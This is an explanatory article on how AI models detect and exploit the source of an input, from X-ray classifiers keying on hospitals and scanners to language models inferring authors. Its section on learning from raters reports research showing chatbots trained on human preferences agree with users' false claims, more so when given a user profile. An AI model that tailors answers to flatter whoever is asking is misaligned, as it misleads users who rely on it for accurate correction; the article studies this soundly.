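# Source cues: how AI models detect where an input comes from and act on who is asking

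## What does it mean for a model to use the source of an input?

A neural network that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays can detect which hospital took each image and raise its estimate when the image comes from a hospital where pneumonia is common. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, found strong signs of this in networks trained on X-rays from two American hospital systems.

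Chatbots can show the same structure. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, includes the user's e-mail address in the text it gives the model. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues found in *user awareness in frontier models* that the model's answers shift slightly, on average, when the address and a few notes point to a well-known AI researcher, even on questions unrelated to that person.

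Nearly every input to an AI model carries some trace of where it came from, and a model can learn to use that trace, often without its developers noticing. The *source* of an input is the person, institution or device it comes from, such as a hospital, a scanner or somebody typing a question. The *content* is the part of the input that should determine the output, such as the lung in the X-ray or the question in the chat. A *source cue* is any feature of the input that reveals its source. The e-mail address is one, and so is the metal token that technicians placed in the corner of the X-rays to mark left and right, because it appeared differently at different hospitals.

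The parts of an input that should affect the output depend on the task, and somebody has to decide what they are before measuring anything. The running example in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, is a program that sorts pictures of birds into landbirds and waterbirds. If the program is supposed to classify the bird, it should ignore the water in the background, but if the task were to sort by habitat, the water would be the relevant content and the bird would be the distraction. The choice is less clear in some medical cases. Breast cancer is more common in women, and *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (Brown, Tomasev and colleagues, 2023) points out that a model that ignores an attribute like sex may diagnose less accurately.

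### Fields, devices and people

Some source cues are explicit fields that state the source outright. These are the easiest cues to find and delete. Digital cameras, for example, record their make, model and settings in their picture files as Exif tags. A chatbot has the *system prompt*, text that the operator of the service puts before the conversation and that the user usually does not see. It mostly holds instructions, but it can also name the user. In one set-up, Zhong and colleagues wrote the user's name, employer and e-mail address into it.

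Deleting them does not remove the traces left by the device or process that produced the input. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, Stojnić et al., 2025) divides these traces by when they arise. Some arise when the picture is taken and depend on the camera model, the aperture and the sensor's sensitivity to light. Others come from later processing, such as JPEG compression, sharpening and resizing. Many are too faint for people to see. Medical images contain similar traces, such as a scanner's noise pattern or the exact shade of the dye a laboratory uses to stain its tissue slides.

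The remaining cues are traces of a person: dialect, spelling, layout, emoji use, and the stock phrases of someone paid to write training examples. Research on bias in language models has often missed them. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) points out that the usual experiment changes an explicit attribute, such as a name, but not the wording, so it cannot detect identity conveyed through writing style. These traces are probably also the hardest to remove, because the same words carry both the trace and the content. An engineer can recompress every photograph in a collection to the same quality and lose little, but rewriting every message in the same standard English risks changing what people asked.

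### Classifiers, tests and shortcuts

A *classifier* is a program that assigns an input to a category, usually by giving each category a probability. Developers normally start by randomly splitting labeled examples into a *training set* and a *test set*. They train the classifier by adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs match the labels in the training set. They then use the test set, which the classifier has not seen, to measure how well it does on new cases.

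The new examples used to test a model come from the same collection as its training examples. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, use a toy problem to show the weakness of such tests. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. Every star in the training set was at the top right or bottom left, and every moon was at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on a test set with the same arrangement but did no better than guessing once the shapes moved, so it had learned position and ignored shape. Position was a *shortcut*, a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but fails when conditions change. Both position and shape predicted the right answer in the training pictures, so the network had no way to learn from them that shape was the intended feature, and no test set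 with the same arrangement could have revealed which one it had learned.

The usual score for a medical classifier is the *AUC* (area under the curve), the chance that the classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. An invented example shows what a source cue can do to this score. Two hospitals each supply 100 X-rays. At the first, 40 of the patients have pneumonia; at the second, 10 do. A rule that never looks at a lung gives every picture from the first hospital the higher score. Now draw one ill and one healthy patient at random:

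- In 48% of draws the ill patient comes from the first hospital and the healthy one from the second, and the rule ranks them correctly.
- In 44% both come from the same hospital, so the rule has to toss a coin and gets half of these right.
- In the remaining 8% the rule ranks them the wrong way round.

The AUC is 0.48 + 0.22 = 0.70, from a rule that contains no medicine at all.

The shortcut in this example arises from a *confounder*, a factor that affects both the input and the label and so makes them correlate. The confounder here is the hospital. It admits sicker patients, which affects the labels, and its technicians use their own kind of token, which affects the pictures. The token and pneumonia therefore occur together, although neither causes the other. Many machine learning papers use "confounder" more loosely, for the feature that the model exploits. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious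 Correlations, and Confounders* recommends calling that feature a shortcut and keeping "confounder" for the common cause. In this example, the token is the source cue, and it becomes a shortcut once a model relies on it.

### What goes on between input and output

A neural network processes its input in layers. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into new numbers, called *activations*. The list of activations that represents a whole input is called its *embedding*, and inputs that the network treats as similar have embeddings that lie close together. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) studies networks whose embeddings are lists of 1,024 numbers. A final prediction layer multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to get the output. The layers before it form the *backbone*.

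A *language model* is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict how a text continues, and a chatbot is a language model trained further to answer people. The chatbot receives the system prompt, any stored notes about the user and the question as one long text. The e-mail address therefore passes through the same layers as the question, and any part of the answer can in principle depend on it.

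To find out what the activations contain, researchers use a *probe*, a simple classifier that learns to predict some property from them. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes how researchers run inputs through a trained model, record the activations at some layer, and train the probe on those activations and labels for the property, without changing the model itself. *Decodability* is how well someone can predict the source from an input or from a model's internal representation of it. If a probe correctly predicts the hospital for 95 out of 100 X-rays, the hospital's decodability is high.

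*Reliance* is how much the source cue changes the model's output. Suppose someone replaces the hospital token on an X-ray with another hospital's and leaves the lung unchanged. If the model's estimated risk of pneumonia rises from 20% to 35%, its reliance on the token is 15 percentage points for that X-ray. A comparison like this, with the same content but different source cues, is called a *matched swap*.

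### Readable, represented, relied upon

We can ask three separate questions about an input's source: whether it can be identified from the input, whether the model represents it, and whether the model's output depends on it. Answering yes to one does not settle the next, and much of the confusion about source cues comes from treating evidence on one question as an answer to another.

Training a classifier to recognise a source is enough to show that the source is readable. Zech and colleagues did this with a separate network trained on hospital labels. Their result showed that the hospital could be identified from the pixels, but not how, if at all, the pneumonia network used that information. Models differ a good deal in what they keep from an image. Ramos and colleagues ran the same photographs through 47 image models and tried to recover the compression, sharpening and resizing from the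 embeddings. This generally worked best for models trained on captioned images and worst for models trained on unlabelled images.

It is harder to tell whether a model represents the source, because the probe used to test this is also trained and can learn to identify the source from features that were not learned for that purpose. Glocker and colleagues took a network that had learned to detect disease in chest X-rays, froze its backbone and trained a new prediction layer to identify the patient's race. (Race is a property of the patient and not of the hospital, but the logic is the same.) The AUC was between 0.78 and 0.80 for the three racial groups in the data. A backbone trained only on everyday photographs gave 0.77 to 0.79, and one with random weights still gave 0.67 to 0.75. The first result therefore doesn't show that the disease network had learned to recognise race, since most of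 the information the probe used was already in the X-rays and almost any transformation of them would have preserved it.

Low probe accuracy needs the same caution. Most probes are linear, meaning that they can only weigh and add activations, so when one fails, the information may still be present in another form, as *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) explains. A successful probe, meanwhile, reveals little about how much of the model's representation the property accounts for. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives an example with a true source cue, speaker identity. In a model tuned for speech recognition, a probe could identify speakers from the top layers with better than baseline accuracy, yet speaker identity contributed very little when the researchers tried to reconstruct those layers from a set of such properties.

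The step people most often skip is showing that a model relies on the information it represents. Belinkov explains that once the researcher has recorded the activations, the probe has no further connection to the model, so its score doesn't show what the model does next. Suppose an embedding has just two numbers, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and a prediction layer computes the risk of disease from *x*₁ + *x*₂. If pictures from one hospital have a higher *x*₁ than pictures from the other, and an *x*₂ that is lower by the same amount, a probe that computes *x*₁ − *x*₂ can identify the hospital perfectly. But the sum is the same for both hospitals, so the estimated risk is too. Glocker and colleagues make the same argument with coloured shapes, and conclude that a positive probe result is necessary but not sufficient for showing that a model uses some information.

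Real networks behave this way too. Brown and colleagues trained many versions of a network that detects fluid around the lungs, and measured how well a probe could recover the patient's age from each. They compared versions with similar average probe errors, between 8.5 and 9.5 years. The network's performance differed by an average of 1.6% per decade of patient age when the training data had been balanced so that ill and healthy patients were of similar age, and by 47% when the ill patients were markedly older. A performance gap is only an indirect sign that a network relies on age, but a difference this large is hard to attribute to how much age information the networks encoded, since the probe recovered age about equally well from each.

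Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, examined a probe that reads from a language model's activations whether a statement is true. They split the activations into thousands of separate features and ranked them in two ways: by how heavily the probe weights them, and by how strongly the model's own "true" or "false" answer responds to them. The top 100 of the two rankings shared 12 features, where chance would have produced less than one. Removing 16 features that ranked high in both changed 13% of the model's answers, compared with 6% for 16 that mattered only to the probe and 1% for 16 random ones. The probe was useful, but most of what it read was not what drove the answers. Some researchers now limit their claims accordingly. *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026), for example, uses probe accuracy only as a measure of decodability and makes no claim about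 causes.

A model can also use information that a probe recovers only weakly. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained an image model to count black shapes on a grid. They then copied activations from one picture's run into another's, a form of *steering*, which means changing a model's internal activations to see whether its output changes. In the middle layers, copying the activations of a single shape from a picture with two shapes into a picture with one made the model answer "two", although probes could recover the count from such activations only weakly. In the last layers, the probes were right more than 90% of the time, but copying the same activations did nothing. This was a toy model on artificial pictures, so the percentages shouldn't be assumed to hold in a hospital. But the result shows that a network's diagnosis may still depend on which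 hospital an image came from, even when a probe struggles to find the hospital in the network's activations.

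## Why does training teach a model to use the source?

Training lowers a model's error on its examples by using any pattern in them that helps. If patients at one hospital are ill more often than patients at another, recognising the hospital helps the model predict illness. A model can learn to do this even when the code is correct and every label is right.

Developers call the error that training minimises the *loss*. With the usual kinds of loss, the lowest average goes to a model whose output for each input equals the true frequency of the label among inputs like it. Write *X* for the input, *Y* for the label and *S* for the source. Probability theory then lets us split the ideal prediction up by source:

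P(*Y* | *X*) = Σₛ P(*Y* | *X*, *S* = *s*) × P(*S* = *s* | *X*)

- P(*Y* | *X*) is the output we want, such as the probability of disease given the X-ray.
- P(*Y* | *X*, *S* = *s*) is the probability of disease if we also knew that the X-ray came from hospital *s*.
- P(*S* = *s* | *X*) is the probability that an X-ray like this one came from hospital *s*. It is close to 0 or 1 when the picture gives its source away.
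- Σₛ means that we add up the products for all the hospitals.

So the ideal prediction is an average of the right answers at each hospital, weighted by how likely the X-ray is to have come from there. The source doesn't affect this prediction if the right answer is the same everywhere, for example because the lung's appearance makes the diagnosis certain. If the right answer differs between hospitals, a cue that helps identify the hospital normally lowers the loss a model can reach.

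### Two hospitals

Two hypothetical hospitals, A and B, supply equal numbers of training X-rays. At A, 30% of patients have the disease, and at B, 1% do. One X-ray shows a shadow that, at both hospitals, is three times as common in ill patients as in healthy ones. To get the probability of disease, we convert the prevalence to odds (ill patients divided by healthy ones), multiply by three and convert the result back to a probability. The table adds a third hospital, C, which supplied no training data.

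| Hospital | Prevalence | Odds before the X-ray | Odds after | Probability of disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 0.43 | 1.29 | 56% |
| B | 1% | 0.010 | 0.030 | 3% |
| C | 10% | 0.11 | 0.33 | 25% |

Without a source cue, the shadow is still weak evidence that the X-ray came from hospital A, where more people are ill. The chance that it came from there is 61%, so the formula gives 0.61 × 56% + 0.39 × 3%, or about 35%. If the X-ray also has a corner marker that differs between hospitals, a model that uses the marker can predict 56% for A's X-rays and 3% for B's. Its average squared error on X-rays with this shadow then falls from 0.229 to 0.161, a drop of almost 30%.

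Both answers are correct when the model is used only at A and B, and a doctor who moved between the two would reason the same way. At hospital C, the right answer is 25%, but the model gives 56% if C's markers look like A's and 3% if they look like B's.

The arithmetic describes the best possible prediction, but it takes an experiment to show whether a real network comes close to it. Zech and colleagues chose X-rays so that pneumonia was roughly ten times as common in one hospital system's images as in another's. With that difference, their network did better on new X-rays from those two systems but not on X-rays from a third.

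### When only the source changes

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, define what a developer might want instead. Let *Z* be whatever should not matter, here the hospital, and let *X*(*z*) be the X-ray we would have seen if *Z* had been *z* and everything else had stayed the same. A model *f* is *counterfactually invariant* to *Z* if

*f*(*X*(*z*)) = *f*(*X*(*z*′)) for all *z* and *z*′.

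In words, the output should not change when only the source changes. A matched swap checks this for one input at a time.

Hardly anyone has two X-rays of the same lungs taken at the same moment in different hospitals, so Veitch and colleagues work out what pattern an invariant model's outputs must show in ordinary data. That pattern depends on how the source and the label come to be related, and on whether the label causes the input or the other way around.

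The disease causes the shadow on an X-ray, so the label causes the input. An invariant model's outputs for ill patients must then have the same distribution at every hospital, and so must its outputs for healthy patients. Film reviews work the same way, because the writer's opinion causes the text.

For votes on whether a product review is helpful, cause and effect run in the opposite direction, because readers base their votes on the text. Suppose that people who buy books both write more cheerful reviews and give more helpful votes. The type of product is then a confounder that links cheerfulness to helpfulness, and a model that is invariant to cheerfulness must have the same distribution of outputs for cheerful and gloomy reviews overall, without splitting them by label. If the two are linked only by how the reviews were selected, the distributions must again match within each label, provided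 that the association is purely spurious.

A developer can turn either condition into a penalty, a term that raises the loss when the distributions differ. But an accurate model of lung disease will predict higher risk on average at hospital A than at hospital B, because more of A's patients are ill. A penalty that pulls the overall outputs for A and B together would do harm, because it would raise the loss for accurate predictions.

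Veitch and colleagues tested this with BERT, a language model that they trained further on Amazon reviews of clothing. In one experiment, they planted a cue by altering common words such as "the" in a way that correlated with the review's score. With the penalty that fitted the causal structure, switching the cue changed 1.4% of the predicted labels. With the other penalty, this figure never fell below 2.8%, and applying it strongly reduced accuracy. In another experiment, the model had to predict whether a product carried the tag "Clothing", and the researchers swapped positive adjectives for negative ones. The wrong penalty made the model more sensitive to this swap than using no penalty did.

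Even the right penalty enforces a condition that is necessary for invariance but not sufficient, so a model can satisfy it and still fail a matched swap. The theorem that extends an invariant model's performance to new places also assumes that the label is as common there as in the training data, but prevalence differs between hospitals. In the example, a model that ignores the hospital answers 35% for every X-ray with the shadow, because 15.5% of the pooled patients are ill. Changing the marker no longer changes its answer, but 35% is still wrong at hospital C. To get the correct answer of 25%, someone has to supply C's prevalence and use it to rescale the odds from 0.55 to 0.33.

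### Guessing the author

For a language model, the label is the next word, and different writers continue the same text differently. In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) apply the formula to a model trained on a mixture of Wikipedia and Reddit. Nobody tells the model which source a text comes from, so the best prediction combines the likely Wikipedia and Reddit continuations, weighted by how much the text so far resembles each source. A few sentences in the style of Reddit could then put the model into what they call a "Reddit mode". They use this example to illustrate the mathematics and did not measure the effect.

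In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) makes the argument about individual writers. If a text begins by announcing the best evidence that rutabagas are sentient, a model needs some idea of what else a person with that opinion would believe to predict the rest. Andreas tested the idea on an artificial encyclopedia of 10,000 short articles. A third of the writers believed one set of statements, a third believed another set, and the rest believed both, even where the two sets contradicted each other. Each article had a single writer, and the training data didn't include labels for the three types of writer.

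A small network learned to distinguish types of author even though it was trained only to predict the next word. A probe on its activations partway through an article identified the type of author with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the network's starting activations to their average for one type, 89% of the statements it wrote were ones that type believed. So the network both represented the type of author and used that representation when writing, though the experiment had only three types of author and no differences in style between them.

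In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) found something similar in records of real people. He trained a network to predict the next character in 16 million online chess games, without giving it the rules or the players' ratings. A probe of the network's activations classified players as strong or weak with 90.5% accuracy, against 69.3% for the same network with random weights. Karvonen then added to the activations a direction that separates strong players' games from weak players' games. The network's win rate against a weak setting of the chess program Stockfish rose from 70% to 72%. Subtracting the direction lowered it to 12%.

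Steering helped more in games that opened with 20 random moves, raising the win rate from 17% to 43%. Karvonen suggests that the network inferred from the random moves that the players were weak, and continued as weak players would. This explanation is an inference, because steering shows only that the direction affects play. Strong and weak players' games also differ in other ways, and the direction may encode some of those differences too.

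Some kinds of training produce the habit more strongly than others. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, generated strings of symbols from 32 artificial grammars, which stand in for sources. They trained some models on the strings alone and others with a tag naming the grammar in front of half the strings. All of the models then had to continue untagged strings. Given only the first five symbols, the models trained without tags produced a grammatical string 81% of the time, while the models trained with complete tags never did. In probes, the models trained with complete tags identified the grammar no better than chance after five symbols, which suggests why they failed. Given 25 symbols, they had caught up.

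The researchers explain this with the same formula. A model that often receives the source as a tag gets less practice at estimating P(*S* = *s* | *X*) from the text. Most language models have learned from text without such tags, and if the result carries over from artificial grammars, models trained this way become the best at guessing the source from a few words.

### Web addresses in the training data

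Researchers can also use tags to test whether a model exploits the source when they supply it. In *pre-training*, the long first stage in which a language model learns from general text, developers usually discard each document's web address. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, instead put the website's name in front of each document, then left it out for the last tenth of training. Their model learned from 160 billion tokens (words and fragments of words) and matched the average score, over ten tests, of an ordinary model that had learned from 240 billion.

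When Gao and colleagues replaced each site's name with a random string, the model's learning sped up just as much. To learn faster, the model needed to know only which documents came from the same site, though the researchers say they do not know the mechanism. The names mattered once the model was in use. With the address of Fact Monster, a trivia site, in front of the question, the model got 60.9% right on a test of common sense. With the address of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts, it got 53.6%. The questions were identical, so this matched swap shows that the model relied on the source cue. Wikipedia's address also made the model's writing less toxic, and it had a smaller effect of the same kind on the ordinary model, which had trained without the tags.

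Others have only partly confirmed the gain. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, could not reproduce the better test scores with Gao and colleagues' procedure. When they mixed tagged and untagged documents throughout training, a model trained with full web addresses performed as well after 60 billion tokens as an ordinarily trained model did after 100 billion. This happened only when the prompt included worked examples. Labels for topic or quality gave no such gain.

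Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond URLs*, later found that quality scores also help if they are fine-grained enough. They also noted that a full address often contains words from the page's title, which the model can copy, so a faster fall in the loss does not by itself show that a model has learned about sources. However, their probes identified which of 13 *Guardian* journalists had written an article, and did so more accurately in models trained with addresses.

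Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) made the most careful comparison in *MAPLE*. They trained pairs of models on the same news articles and varied only whether each article was tagged with its web address, country and continent. They then asked questions whose answer depends on the country, such as which agency publishes the census, and named first one country and then another before the question. The larger model trained with tags shifted towards the right answer in both countries for 24.1% of the questions, compared with 21.4% for the matching model trained without them. The difference was small because the model without tags had learned most of this from the text alone. Developers of large models have nevertheless adopted the method. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the report on an open model of that name, describes putting the content type, language, domain and source before each training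 example.

### Learning from raters

After pre-training, developers usually train a chatbot on human judgements. People compare pairs of answers, a second model called a *reward model* learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the chatbot learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly. If raters like to hear their own opinions, this can teach the chatbot to fit its answers to the person asking. Researchers call it *sycophancy* when the chatbot goes along with something it should correct.

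Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove when an idealised version of the training makes a model more sycophantic. The new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability times *e* to the power β*r*, where *r* is the answer's reward and β is how strongly the training favours high-reward answers. Suppose a chatbot agrees with a false claim in 40% of its answers and corrects it in the rest, and each agreeing answer earns half a point more than each correction. The share of agreeing answers rises to 52% with β = 1 and to 83% with β = 4. A slight preference for agreement among the raters can therefore become a strong habit in the model. If the corrections earned more, the share would fall.

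The evidence on why training teaches a model to use the source has become weaker. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) analysed the comparisons Anthropic had collected to make its chatbot more helpful, and found that agreement with the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of which answer people chose. In the same data, people also favoured truthful answers.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, returned to Anthropic's data and added two other collections, this time recording whether the user's claim deserved agreement. People chose the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of the comparisons in Anthropic's data and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote on answers, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a collection from five countries.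 The gap was often largest where agreement was appropriate. But for invalid claims about morals or relationships, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's raters slightly preferred the less agreeable one. Whether a chatbot learns to agree with such claims probably depends a good deal on whose ratings it gets.

A chatbot may also learn to work out who is asking from faint traces, but this is an inference from the formula that none of these comparisons tests directly. With reward in place of the label, the formula implies that if different people reward different answers, and their messages reveal who they are, then working out who is asking raises the reward. Consistent with this, when Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a profile of the user directly before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points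 across 14 chatbots. But earlier conversation also raised it, even when that conversation came from a different person, so not all of the effect comes from fitting the answer to the individual.

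## Do medical image classifiers rely on the hospital and the scanner?

Many early medical image classifiers relied at least partly on the hospital and the scanner. Studies from 2018 to 2021 established this, using networks that are small by current standards. These studies are still the clearest evidence on the subject, because the researchers knew where each image came from and could vary how closely the source was linked to the diagnosis.

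### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

The journal version of Zech, Badgeley and colleagues' study, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), used 158,323 chest X-rays: 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH) in Maryland, 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from a network in Indiana. Of the Mount Sinai X-rays, 34.2% were labeled as showing pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH ones and 1.0% of the Indiana ones.

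The researchers trained a network to name the hospital system an X-ray came from, and it made only 14 mistakes on 30,450 new X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai. It was right more than 99.9% of the time for each of those two, and 95.6% of the time for Indiana. The metal token in the corner of the image helped, but the network could identify the hospital system without it. When the researchers divided each NIH X-ray into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions per image each indicated NIH with at least 95% certainty, so cropping out the token would probably not have hidden the hospital system.

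In the invented example with two hospitals, a rule that never looks at a lung had an AUC of 0.70. On real X-rays it did better. Zech and colleagues scored each X-ray only by how common pneumonia was at its hospital system, and got an AUC of 0.861 on new X-rays from Mount Sinai and NIH combined. We can nearly reproduce this from the counts for the full dataset. The rule amounts to calling every Mount Sinai X-ray positive and every NIH X-ray negative. Its *true positive rate* (TPR) is the share of X-rays with pneumonia that it calls positive, and its *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of X-rays without pneumonia that it calls positive:

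- TPR = 14,515 / (14,515 + 1,353) = 0.915
- FPR = 27,881 / (27,881 + 110,767) = 0.201

As before, the AUC is the chance of a correct ranking, here TPR × (1 − FPR), plus half the chance that both X-rays come from the same system. This simplifies to

AUC = 1/2 + (TPR − FPR)/2 = 1/2 + (0.915 − 0.201)/2 ≈ 0.857.

The published figure is slightly higher because the researchers calculated it on the test set alone, where the proportions differ a little.

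The network trained on both systems' X-rays scored 0.931 on the combined test set, higher than the rule, but only 0.805 on Mount Sinai's X-rays alone and 0.733 on NIH's alone. Networks trained on only one system's X-rays scored 0.802 at Mount Sinai and 0.750 at NIH, so pooling the data hardly changed how well the network could tell ill patients from healthy ones within either system. Its score was higher on the combined test because ranking Mount Sinai's patients above NIH's also raised the score there.

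In Indiana, the pooled network scored 0.815, well below its 0.931 on the combined test but no worse than the 0.756 and 0.725 of the networks trained on one system. The harm was that the combined test exaggerated how good the network was. A hospital that bought it because of the 0.931 would have got worse performance than it expected, although the network might still have been the best of the three.

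### Changing only the prevalence

These results don't prove that the difference in prevalence caused the network to use the hospital, since the hospitals also differed in their patients and equipment. Zech and colleagues therefore put together five sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH. Pneumonia affected 5% of patients in every set, but the researchers varied how the cases were divided between the two systems. They trained a network on each set and tested it both on new X-rays from the same mixture and on X-rays from Indiana. Zech and colleagues give the full results in the earlier version of the paper:

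| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC on the same mixture | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When pneumonia was equally common in the two hospital systems, the network did about equally well on the mixture and in Indiana. The more the prevalence differed, the better the networks did on the mixture, whichever system had more pneumonia. That pattern is hard to explain unless the networks used information about which hospital system an image came from.

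The scores in the Indiana column are less certain because only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia. The 95% confidence intervals overlap, running from 0.645 to 0.819 for the balanced network and from 0.552 to 0.730 for the one in the top row. The experiment firmly shows that unequal prevalence inflated the score on the mixture, but it only suggests that the networks became worse at detecting pneumonia elsewhere.

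A model trained only on one hospital's X-rays can still learn to rely on the department or the scanner. A network correctly identified whether each of 6,254 portable X-rays from Mount Sinai was taken on the wards or in the emergency department. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency department's images with light and dark reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they reviewed the images by hand.

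### Hip fractures and matched patients

Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Learning Predicts Hip Fracture using Confounding Patient and Healthcare Variables*, asked how much a classifier's score would drop if the test patients with and without fractures were alike in other respects. They trained models on 17,587 hip X-rays from Mount Sinai's health system and tested them on another 5,970. The models had to predict the fracture, five facts about the patient, such as age and any recent fall, and 14 facts about how the hospital handled the case, such as the department and the scanner.

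The models predicted all 20 variables better than chance. They told the two most common scanner models apart with an AUC of 1.00. The AUC was 0.79 for predicting whether the doctor had marked the X-ray as a priority and 0.78 for predicting the fracture itself. A model given only the 14 facts about how the hospital handled the case, without the image, predicted fractures with an AUC of 0.89. Adding the image did not improve its predictions.

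To find out what the image model relied on, Badgeley and colleagues made smaller test sets in which they paired each of the 207 X-rays showing a fracture with a similar one that did not. They made the pairs more and more alike:

- With randomly chosen partners, the AUC was 0.77.
- With partners of similar age and the same sex, it was 0.76.
- With partners alike in all five patient facts, it was 0.67.
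- With partners also alike in how the hospital had handled them, including the scanner, it was 0.52, which is not distinguishable from guessing.

This is better evidence of reliance than the AUC of 1.00 for the scanner, which showed only that the scanner could be decoded. Once the patient and hospital variables no longer helped, the model had almost no ability left to find fractures. A developer who had matched only for age and sex, as people often do, would have missed this reliance.

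However, the model was weak. To train many models quickly, Badgeley and colleagues shrank each X-ray to 299 by 299 pixels, passed it through a network trained on everyday photographs, and reduced the resulting embedding to ten numbers, which may not be enough to describe a thin crack in a bone. They repeated the test on a stronger network, built by William Gale and colleagues at the University of Adelaide, and its AUC was 0.99 with both random and matched partners. That network first zoomed in on the hip joint and then processed it at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels.

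So a classifier doesn't have to rely on the hospital, and a good view of the bone probably makes it less likely to. But the Adelaide test was easier to pass, because the researchers had fewer facts to match patients on and those facts were less closely tied to fractures.

### Tumour slides

Pathologists diagnose cancer from thin slices of tissue, which a laboratory stains with two dyes and then scans. These steps leave traces in the image that vary between laboratories, which mix the dyes differently, leave them on for different lengths of time, and use different scanner settings. In *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021) studied these traces using slides from more than 3,000 patients with six types of cancer. The slides came from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection with contributions from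 many hospitals.

Their networks identified which hospital had submitted a slide with an average AUC between 0.964 and 0.998, depending on the cancer. Most of each hospital's signature probably comes from the laboratory rather than from differences between the hospitals' patients, because a network given the patients' clinical details instead of the slides had an average AUC of only 0.623.

The usual remedy is *colour normalisation*, which adjusts every slide to the same range of colours. Howard and colleagues tried several versions, including converting the slides to greyscale, and the average AUC for recognising the hospital stayed above 0.85 for every cancer. Normalisation evened out average colour and brightness but did much less to reduce differences in texture, meaning how neighbouring pixels vary together. In a simulation, the researchers slightly shifted the colours of 23 of 69 slides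 from a single hospital. A network could pick out the altered slides perfectly before normalisation, and its AUC was still 0.934 after the most effective method.

To see how much this matters for diagnosis, Howard and colleagues compared two kinds of *cross-validation*. In ordinary cross-validation, researchers divide the data into parts called folds (three in this case), train on two, test on the third, and repeat until each fold has served as the test. Every hospital's slides are spread across all three folds, so the network is always tested on hospitals that also supplied training data. In *site-preserving cross-validation*, all of a hospital's slides go into the same fold, so each round is a held-out-source test, in which the network is tested only on hospitals that supplied none of its training data.

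The difficulty is that whole hospitals don't divide neatly. If one hospital supplied most of the patients with some mutation, the fold that contains it will have too many of them. Howard and colleagues let a computer search for the most even division. Let *m*(*s*, *c*) be 1 if hospital *s* goes into fold *c* and 0 if not, let *n*(*s*, *f*) be the number of its patients with label *f*, and let *N*(*f*) be the total number with that label. The computer then minimises

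Σ (Σₛ *m*(*s*, *c*) × *n*(*s*, *f*) − *N*(*f*)/3)²,

where the outer sum runs over all folds and labels, and each hospital must go into exactly one fold. The bracket is the difference between the number of patients with a label in a fold and the number a perfectly even split would put there. This method matched the balance of ordinary cross-validation for 32 of the 58 properties they studied. For seven, all in colorectal cancer, the folds remained noticeably uneven.

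Across the 58 properties, the average AUC was 0.069 lower with site-preserving cross-validation than with ordinary cross-validation. With ordinary cross-validation, networks appeared able to predict 56 of the properties from the slides. For 20 of those 56, the networks did not do detectably better than chance on slides from hospitals that were not in their training data.

The models could still predict most properties that pathologists can see under the microscope, such as tumour grade or whether a breast cancer has oestrogen receptors. They could also still predict several mutations, including BRAF in colorectal cancer. The score for predicting how long patients with one type of lung cancer would go without their disease getting worse fell from a modest 0.589 to 0.485. Some of the mutations that the models predicted less well were rare, so chance may account for part of the decline.

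Predictions of the patient's ancestry, which the researchers knew from genetic data, were among those that worsened most. In breast cancer, the AUC fell from 0.798 to 0.507. The networks had apparently used the hospital's signature to infer ancestry, and with it much of what people call ethnicity, since hospitals serve different populations. In colorectal cancer, the AUC fell only from 0.883 to 0.795, so either the tissue carries some information about ancestry or the networks found cues that hospitals share.

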